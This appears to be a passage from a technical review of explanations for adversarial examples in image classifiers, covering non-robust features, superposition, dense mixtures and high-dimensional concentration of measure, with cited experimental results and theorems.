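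The network was robust after one pass through the data. With further training, it memorised the wrong labels, which forced its output to change steeply between nearly identical images. Overfitting to noisy labels is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, although the task does not show how much it contributes to those found on photographs.

Nakkiran's deeper objection is that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. A feature assigns a value to every possible image, but the data determine that value only on images that occur. For any robust feature, one can define another that agrees with it on all natural images but takes the opposite value on images very close to them. This second feature counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features, whatever its structure. The definition alone therefore cannot be used to tell whether a network's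 fragile feature reflects the data or the network's behaviour on images near the data. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh likewise leaves finding a better definition as an open problem.

### Faint parts of visible patterns

Even if a non-robust feature does respond to a pattern in photographs, the pattern may be familiar to people. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) contrast two possibilities. The feature could respond to an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the visible object, or to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker could change that texture without altering the dog's shape. Springer and colleagues call features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

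One test for entanglement used networks trained on adversarial examples with deterministic targets, so that only non-robust features could help. These networks were then tested on images rebuilt from a robust network's activations, in which only robust features should be useful. If the non-robust features were artefacts unrelated to the robust ones, accuracy on these images should be at or below chance.

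On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, accuracy was between 21.8% and 24.4%, depending on which robust network rebuilt the images. Chance is about 11% if the groups are equally common. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 11.1% to 14.3%, where chance is 10%. The results support some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 effect is small. The test also assumes that the rebuilt images contain no separate non-robust patterns, which is doubtful.

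Springer and colleagues also found that networks share some features more than others. An ordinary network correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another ordinary network's activations. It correctly classified 79.9% when the images were rebuilt from the activations of a network adversarially trained with a tiny ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Attacks made on slightly robust networks also transferred better, especially those aimed at a particular wrong class. These results suggest that an ordinary network's most fragile features are partly specific to that network, and that slightly robust features are more widely shared.

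*Natural Jammers* reports a related finding on unmodified ImageNet photographs. It examines 2,140 images, out of 50,000, that an ordinary ResNet-50 gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network on up to 31.8% of them. But transplanting that detail onto photographs that both networks classified correctly reproduced the wrong answer only 0.17% of the time. The fine detail misled the network almost only in combination with the rest of its own image, which fits the idea of entanglement. However, any two imperfect networks will disagree on some images, and some of the corrected errors may be borderline cases that many small changes would have fixed.

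### Usefulness under other training methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should be useful whatever method a network learns by. They compared four methods:

- Supervised learning trains a network to predict labels.
- Contrastive learning trains it to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
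- Diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

The last three methods are self-supervised, meaning they use no labels. Li and colleagues trained networks by each method on images meant to contain only robust or only non-robust features, both extracted from supervised networks. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activations and tested it on ordinary images. They report accuracy as a share of what the same method achieves when trained on the original images.

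On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features gave 64.5% of normal accuracy under supervised learning but only 14.1% under diffusion. Robust features gave 88.0% under supervised learning and 86.1% under diffusion. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached 30.7% of its normal accuracy with non-robust features and 79.1% with robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. They compare these features to backdoors, which are meaningless patterns planted in training images to trigger a particular answer.

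The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because non-robust features help to classify unmodified photographs, as the deterministic relabelling experiment shows. A planted pattern does not occur in those photographs, so learning it doesn't help to classify them.

The test is also harder for non-robust features than for robust ones. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit until they showed the labelled object, but limited the non-robust changes to 0.5 in ℓ2. A change of that size accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance in a CIFAR-10 image's colour values, if their standard deviation is 0.25. A network that learns to fill in missing patches can ignore it with almost no increase in error. The linear classifier then has to predict labels that match only the part the network ignored. A low score here shows that the method discarded the pattern, but doesn't show that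 the pattern fails to predict labels in photographs.

A further experiment avoids part of this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks as well, and started from random noise so that no visible object competed with the pattern. These are the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
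|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.71% | 60.02% | 10.09% | 13.66% |
| Masked | 12.02% | 21.65% | 22.19% | 15.47% |
| Diffusion | 14.07% | 14.11% | 18.07% | 31.08% |

Each set of non-robust features worked best for the training method it came from, and supervised learning made little use of any of them even though it had the labels. This is better evidence that the training method determines which non-robust features a network can use.

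Adversarial examples also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Some of this gap came from the design of the attack. An attack that used the contrastive training objective reduced a contrastive network's classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler attack, which pushed the image's internal representation away from its original value, reduced it to 33.20%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

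Usefulness for other tasks is a reasonable test of whether a feature captures something general about an object. It is too strict a test of whether the feature is in the data, because a pattern can predict one set of labels under one set of conditions and be useless elsewhere. For example, networks trained only on non-robust features of medical images could predict diagnoses in the original images, but on most of the five sets their accuracy fell to barely above chance when the researchers made modest changes to blur, noise or contrast.

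### Measuring the share of bugs

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) tries to measure how many adversarial examples use patterns in the data and how many are "adversarial bugs" peculiar to one set of weights. It uses an ensemble of four networks with the same design and training as the attacked network but different random starting weights. A perturbation that changes a pattern all the networks learned from the data should also change the ensemble's output, while one that exploits a quirk of the attacked network should have little effect on it.

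The paper measures the reaction with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. It divides the distance between the ensemble's average outputs $\tilde f$ for the original and attacked images by a typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes, $\rho$:

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{original}})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{\text{attacked}})\big)}{\rho}.$$

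A value of 1 means that the ensemble's predictions for the two versions differ as much as its predictions for, say, a real cat and a real dog. Suppose the ensemble normally identifies both cats and dogs with 95% confidence. If an attack lowers its confidence that a picture shows a cat from 95% to only 90%, the value is about 0.1. The paper counts examples below cut-offs of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, all of which require the ensemble's predictions to stay almost unchanged.

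The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step attack. The shares are of successful attacks only.

| Training | Budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 27.8% |
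| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network, bugs make up most successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at the usual 8/255. The same trend appears on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the share below 0.10 falls from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255. An adversarially trained network has a smaller share of bugs than the ordinary network when the two are compared at budgets that leave them with similar robust accuracy (36.6% at 8/255, against 64.3% at 1/255). Its share is larger when both are attacked at 8/255 (36.6% against 0.2%), but the ordinary network has almost no robust accuracy left at that budget.

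These shares reflect what one attack finds, not how many bugs exist. At 8/255, the standard attack produced almost no bugs, but Nakkiran's attack found non-transferring examples for 98.6% of images. The bugs still exist at the larger budget, but an ordinary gradient now leads the attacker to patterns that all the networks share.

To support its measure, the paper repeats Nakkiran's learning experiment, in which training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 33.4% accuracy and training on non-transferring ones gave 7.8%. It also alters both kinds of adversarial example with the small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that the networks had seen in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferring ones reverted to the original label.

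The best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate comes from an experiment with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, whereas adversarial training changes the images. Sharpness-aware minimisation cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the features that the ensemble shares stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose at 1/255 but stayed below 1% at 8/255. These results agree with Engstrom and colleagues' argument that fixing bugs alone would not remove adversarial examples.

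The measure is less able to show that the remaining adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data. Four networks with the same architecture and training method could share a flaw caused by either one, and $JS_\Delta$ would count attacks on that flaw as attacks on data features. According to the paper, the two kinds of example probably form a continuum, so an ensemble whose output moves halfway could be responding to a mixture of both.

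The last experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* examines why networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' robustified images are less robust than adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues had taken this gap as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0% after training on the robustified images and 61.6% after adversarial training. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so bugs do not explain most of the gap.

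The new networks had apparently found non-robust features in images meant to contain none. When the researchers rebuilt the training images again, this time from one of these networks' activations, the new images looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. The researchers conclude that features depend on both the dataset and how a network processes the images.

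## Features that share directions inside the network

A feature may be fragile because of how a network stores it, even if the underlying pattern in the data is robust. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often treat a feature, such as "floppy ear", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A layer with 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. When a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition, some directions overlap, and activating one feature changes the readings of others, an effect called interference.

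In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that small networks use superposition when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. They also suggested that superposition is linked to adversarial examples.

### Why sparse features can share space

Their toy network compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into a smaller number of units and then tries to rebuild it:

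$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. With five features and two units, the network's solution depended on sparsity, meaning how often the features were absent. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

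Three features in two dimensions show why this works. Let their directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. Before the ReLU, the readout of the first feature is

$$x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3.$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are present at strength 1, their readouts are only ½ each. But if each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only 0.7% of them, so the network stores three features in two units and is rarely wrong.

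An attacker can choose the rare combinations. Raising the second and third features by 0.2 each lowers the first feature's readout from 1 to 0.8, although the first feature has not changed. If the attacker can change the feature strengths by at most ε in ℓ2 norm, the best attack changes all three features and moves the readout by √1.5 ε, or about 1.22ε. Without overlap, the attacker could move the readout by only ε.

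An increase of 22% would not explain much, but the effect grows as more features share the space. If $n$ features of equal length are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the factor is $\sqrt{n/m}$, or about 2.2 for five features per dimension. The effect can be much larger when the budget limits each feature separately. Suppose a feature in a 400-dimensional layer has 1,000 neighbours, each with an overlap of ±0.05, which is typical of random directions. If an ordinary input activates ten neighbours at strength 1, they typically shift the feature's readout by about 0.16, and a bias of −0.3 would usually suppress this false reading. An attacker who changes every neighbour by only 0.02, with the right signs, shifts the readout by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.

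The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, except that overlaps between features replace the weights on pixels. Gorton and Lewis add that the attack can compound, because the false activations it produces in one layer are inputs to the next. These calculations start from small changes in the features, but someone attacking a photograph can change only its pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far those changes move the features.

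### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks with changes of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. This roughly matches the calculation above, since squared error grows with the square of $\sqrt{n/m}$. Elhage and colleagues point out that unlimited data might not help, because superposition would still be the best solution for sparse features. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with 80% of the input's length. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

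Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 units. They trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, with each feature present between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition and generally greater vulnerability to a one-step gradient attack. But vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs, so it depends on more than the number of features per dimension.

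This intervention changes the data as well as the network, since sparsity is a property of the inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs are active to pass a change on. Their second intervention avoids this problem by holding the data fixed. They trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and these networks had fewer features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one pair they compared, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Many of the networks trained on the mixture were also more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

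The toy networks reconstruct their inputs and have no classes, so the experiments show larger reconstruction errors, not misclassifications.

### What the ResNet18 experiment measures

Nobody knows the full list of features in an image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. They reasoned that more superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. On ResNet18s trained for ImageNet with ℓ2 perturbation budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

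The researchers could not think of a change other than reduced superposition that would lower the reconstruction error. But if adversarial training makes a network drop fragile cues, the network has fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall even if the fragile cues, rather than the overlaps between features, had caused the vulnerability.

They also found that, in the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary images activated an average of 126 autoencoder features, while images from a multi-step attack activated 351. This fits the interference explanation, since an attack that works through interference should activate many features. But the one-step attack raised the average only to 128, and they didn't compare the attacks with random noise of the same size.

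### A classification task with a known right answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) built a classification task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains several numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A linear network must pass this information through $m$ units before it outputs the class scores. The researchers could recalculate the correct class after any change to the input, so they could exclude attacks that changed it.

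When $m$ equalled $k$, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 as the number of classes per unit rises:

| Network | $k/m = 1$ | $k/m = 2$ | $k/m = 3$ | $k/m = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five units | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes cannot explain the pattern, although it rises with superposition along each row and a task with more classes might be harder to defend. The network with ten classes in five units had 87.2% robust accuracy, while the one with eight classes in two units had only 11.1%. This is good evidence that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples in this task. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

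They also derive the best attack. If $W_e$ maps the input to the $m$ units and $w_c$ is the direction that the network reads as class $c$, the change that most increases the score of class $t$ relative to class $s$ is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s).$$

The attack changes the inputs for a third class in proportion to that class's overlap with $w_t - w_s$. Perturbations from a gradient-based attack matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than the table, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference in scores. A gradient attack should find it with or without superposition.

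### Transfer through shared overlaps

The best attack depends on the dot products between feature directions, and rotating or reflecting all the directions together doesn't change those products. Two networks whose feature arrangements differ only by a rotation or reflection therefore have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data determine how similar the arrangements are, because training tends to reduce overlap between features that often occur together.

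They tested this by training networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and attacks transferred between them 5% of the time. When each class's inputs tended to occur with those of one partner class, the rate was 33%. When the classes formed a ring, with neighbours tending to occur together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and the rate was 98%.

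This would explain why transfer is partial and why it does not require shared training images. The transfer rates were measured only on the synthetic task, although separately trained vision transformers did learn similar arrangements of the CIFAR-10 classes. However, a transformer first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 learned an arrangement that differed from run to run. If attacks transfer because networks share overlaps in the last layer, they should transfer less well between networks adapted this way.

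### Setting superposition in one layer of an image network

Stevinson and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing one on real networks. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and varied the layer's width. On CIFAR-10, widening it from two units to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12.

Superposition in this layer predicted how attacks changed the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", roughly as the overlaps would suggest. The correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two units and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the correlation with two units is unavoidable, because ten class scores computed from two numbers cannot move independently.

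But superposition in this layer did not predict whether attacks would succeed:

| Units | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The attack succeeded on about 80% of the images that the network had originally classified correctly when the layer had two units, and 85% when it had ten. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images did rise with the width of the layer. The figures are also a problem for the superposition account, because removing most of the overlap eliminated the adversarial examples in the synthetic task but hardly helped in the transformer's last layer. Superposition in the earlier layers, which this experiment did not control, could still explain the vulnerability.

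### A measure that gives a different answer

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how widely a layer's activity is spread over the autoencoder's features. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation, the number of effective features is

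$$F = e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units. Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the correlation between the two was 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features while later layers gained many.

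These results contradict the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. They are easier to reconcile with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results, since adversarial training tended to reduce the number of features on harder tasks, and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

The results are weaker evidence against the broader account, because $F$ measures how many features a layer uses, not how their directions overlap. If the number of effective features in a layer of 512 units rose from 100 to 200, their directions could still all be at right angles to each other. A network could also gain features while rearranging them so that the most damaging overlaps disappear. Testing the broader account would require measuring the overlaps an attacker can exploit, which neither reconstruction error nor $F$ does.

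### Dense mixtures without crowding

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) had earlier described a similar weakness with a different cause. In its model, each input is a sparse combination of hidden features plus noise, and a two-layer ReLU network learns a label that depends on all the features. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives the network nearly perfect standard accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

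They call the cause a dense mixture. Each step of gradient descent moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average. The neuron comes to respond mainly to useful features, but it also gains small weights on very many others. Suppose it has an unwanted weight of 0.005 on each of 10,000 features. An ordinary input with 25 active features, each of strength 0.2, typically changes the neuron's response by only 0.005 through these weights. An attack of length 0.1, spread over all 10,000 features with the right signs, changes it by 0.05, ten times as much.

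Adversarial training removes these mixtures and leaves most of each neuron's weights in place. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%, but most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

An attacker exploits dense mixtures of features in much the same way as interference, through many small unwanted responses. But the hidden features in this model are all at right angles and don't outnumber the input dimensions. The mixtures come from gradient descent, so this kind of weakness doesn't require more features than dimensions.

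The two accounts also differ on when attacks transfer between independently trained networks. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that attacks transfer in their setting, where the hidden features are independent of one another. This happens because the mixtures depend on the data and gradient descent, not on the random starting weights. Stevinson and colleagues found almost no transfer in their task when the inputs were independent. The tasks and networks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that shared overlaps are not the only possible source of transfer.

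### A rival to non-robust features, or a mechanism

Unlike reliance on non-robust features, superposition can make a network fail even when it relies on a robust pattern. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature may be robust if the network stores it at right angles to the directions that decide the class, but fragile if it overlaps with them. In their synthetic task, the sums that determine the correct class still give the right answer after the attack, but the network gives the input the wrong class.

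When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its overlapping features differently and attacks rarely transferred between networks, much like Nakkiran's non-transferring examples. Superposition is therefore a plausible cause of adversarial bugs, which exploit one network's quirks and carry no useful pattern from the data. No one has yet tested whether overlaps cause Nakkiran's examples in image networks.

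Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment is harder to explain this way, because networks trained on perturbed images learned to recognise ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. Suppose a network's "wing" direction overlaps with several textures, and an attacker adds faint traces of those textures to a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a plane. If a second network has the same overlaps, the textures also activate its "wing" feature, and training on the label "plane" teaches it to associate wings with planes. If its overlaps are different, it learns to associate only the textures with planes, which doesn't help it classify real photographs.

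If this explanation is right, networks should learn most from the perturbations that transfer best, as Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran found. But the same result would be expected if networks relied on non-robust features. One way to distinguish the two explanations would be to repeat the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' ring-shaped data, without letting the attacker change the inputs that count as evidence for the target or original class. If a new network still learned the correct classes, shared overlaps would be enough to explain the result.

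## Small error rates and the geometry of high dimensions

Feature-based accounts attribute the failures to flaws in the cues a network has learned or in how it stores them. Other researchers argue that ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the failures. Hardly any classifier is perfect, and in a space with many dimensions, almost every input can lie close to a misclassified one even when mistakes are very rare. This argument relies on a mathematical fact called concentration of measure.

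### Concentration of measure

Suppose a classifier labels points on a sphere of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, and is wrong on a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface. Most points are far from the cap. A point on the equator, for example, is 1.27 from the cap's edge in a straight line.

On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. The cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10. About 99% of all points therefore lie within 0.21 of the cap, although two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

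A cap is also the best case, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that no other set covering 1% of the sphere is further from the remaining points on average.

To describe concentration in general, let $A_\varepsilon$ contain every point within distance ε of a set $A$, and let μ measure probability. The concentration function is

$$\alpha(\varepsilon)=\sup\{1-\mu(A_\varepsilon) : \mu(A)\ge\tfrac12\}.$$

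The concentration function $\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is the largest share of a distribution that can lie further than ε from a set with at least half the probability. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives the bound $\alpha(\varepsilon)\le e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ for points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, whatever its dimension. Opposite corners of the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images are about 55 apart in ℓ2 distance, but at least 95.7% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from any set that fills half of it.

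An explanation of adversarial examples along these lines needs three premises:

1. The classifier is wrong on more than a negligible share of the distribution.
2. The distribution is concentrated, so a set with that share of the probability is close to nearly every input.
3. The distance matches human judgement, so a nearby error looks like the original and has the same true label.

Each premise can fail without the others. A perfect classifier makes no errors. Photographs may be distributed very differently from points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. Changes of the same ℓ2 length can look different, since a change of length 1 can be a faint speckle over a whole CIFAR-10 image or a single colour value going from 0 to 1.

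### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a distribution they knew exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere it came from. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points.

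They then looked for errors with a gradient-based attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so its true label could not change. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors.

These errors lie on the data manifold, but in some tasks most adversarial examples do not. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a visual task in which confining the attack to the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors.

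For any classifier that is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues show that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10. One error in ten million allows 0.23, and one in $10^{20}$ allows 0.41. A large gain in accuracy therefore buys only a little robustness. Across 60 networks of three designs, the measured distances were close to this limit whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate.

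A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. After a rotation of the input, it assigns a point to the outer sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 > 1.$$

The classifier classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million new ones, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range.

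Suppose that 250 of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half its squared length in each group. The sum is then close to 0.8, so the network classifies the point correctly. Only about one point in $10^{17}$ has enough of its squared length in the second group to raise the sum above 1. An attacker can reach such a point by moving a typical point a distance of 0.26.

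Errors are avoidable even in this task. With unlimited data, the same network learned 500 correct coefficients and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the spheres by another method. But when Gilmer and colleagues set all the coefficients to correct values before training, the network had adversarial examples after 1,000 steps of ordinary training. Training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

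The distances to the errors are also small only compared with the distances between random points. The two spheres are 0.3 apart, so an ideal boundary halfway between them would be 0.15 from the inner sphere, closer than the average error the attack found.

### Errors in noisy images

Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but researchers can add noise whose distribution they do know. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ in each colour value makes the classifier wrong on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the distance from the original image to the boundary is

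$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each value, and a classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it affects whether the image crosses it. That part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any number of dimensions and exceeds 0.23 in 1% of cases, so the boundary is 0.23 from the original photograph. The whole noise vector has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, which is nearly 170 times the distance to the boundary.

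This fits Sutton and colleagues' finding that random noise the size of an attack is almost harmless, while much larger noise is harmful. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained networks on noise the size of an attack, which did not help, but Ford and colleagues trained on much larger noise and found a moderate gain in robustness to attacks.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction for a flat boundary. They conclude that adversarial examples are no nearer than one should expect from the networks' error rates in noise.

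The formula fits some images and networks less well. When noise of 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, errors were instead further away than the formula predicts.

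Ford and colleagues have a theorem about the noisy copies themselves that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. To keep the median distance at 0.5 when σ is 0.1, a classifier would need an error rate below about three in ten million. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images. If that error rate held for every image, half the noisy copies would lie within 0.11 of an error, although the noise itself has a length of about 8.3.

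The theorem does not cover the clean photograph at the center of the noise. For that photograph, the link between noise and attacks is an observation about particular networks. One exception is an adversarially trained MNIST network that became robust to small changes without getting better at classifying noisy digits. Even where the link holds, it does not explain why networks misclassify noisy images that people can still recognize.

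### Theorems that cover every classifier

Several theorems are meant to show that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples on certain distributions. They differ mainly in their assumptions about the data.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator $g$ turns a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, so changing the list by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If the classifier assigns no more than half the images to any one class, the share of images whose answer changes within a distance η is at least

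$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/2L^2}.$$

For η = 2$L$, this is 83%. If $L$ is 1 and a typical image has length √$d$, a change of length 2 is a fifth of the image's length when $d$ is 100 and a fiftieth when $d$ is 10,000.

They extend the result to changes that transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and no class is too large, then the same expression minus 2δ is a lower bound on the fraction of images for which a single change alters both answers. With 5% disagreement, the 83% becomes 73%. This would explain why one perturbation can fool two networks, but not why both give the same wrong answer.

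The theorem applies even to a classifier that makes no errors, because it covers every change of answer. A perfect classifier also changes its answer where one class really turns into another. The altered image then has a new true label, and the premise about human judgement fails. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people do withstand small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many inputs.

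Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop the generator and assume that the images of a class are spread over the cube of possible images with a density of at most $U$. A density of 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to that class, a random image from it is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

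$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

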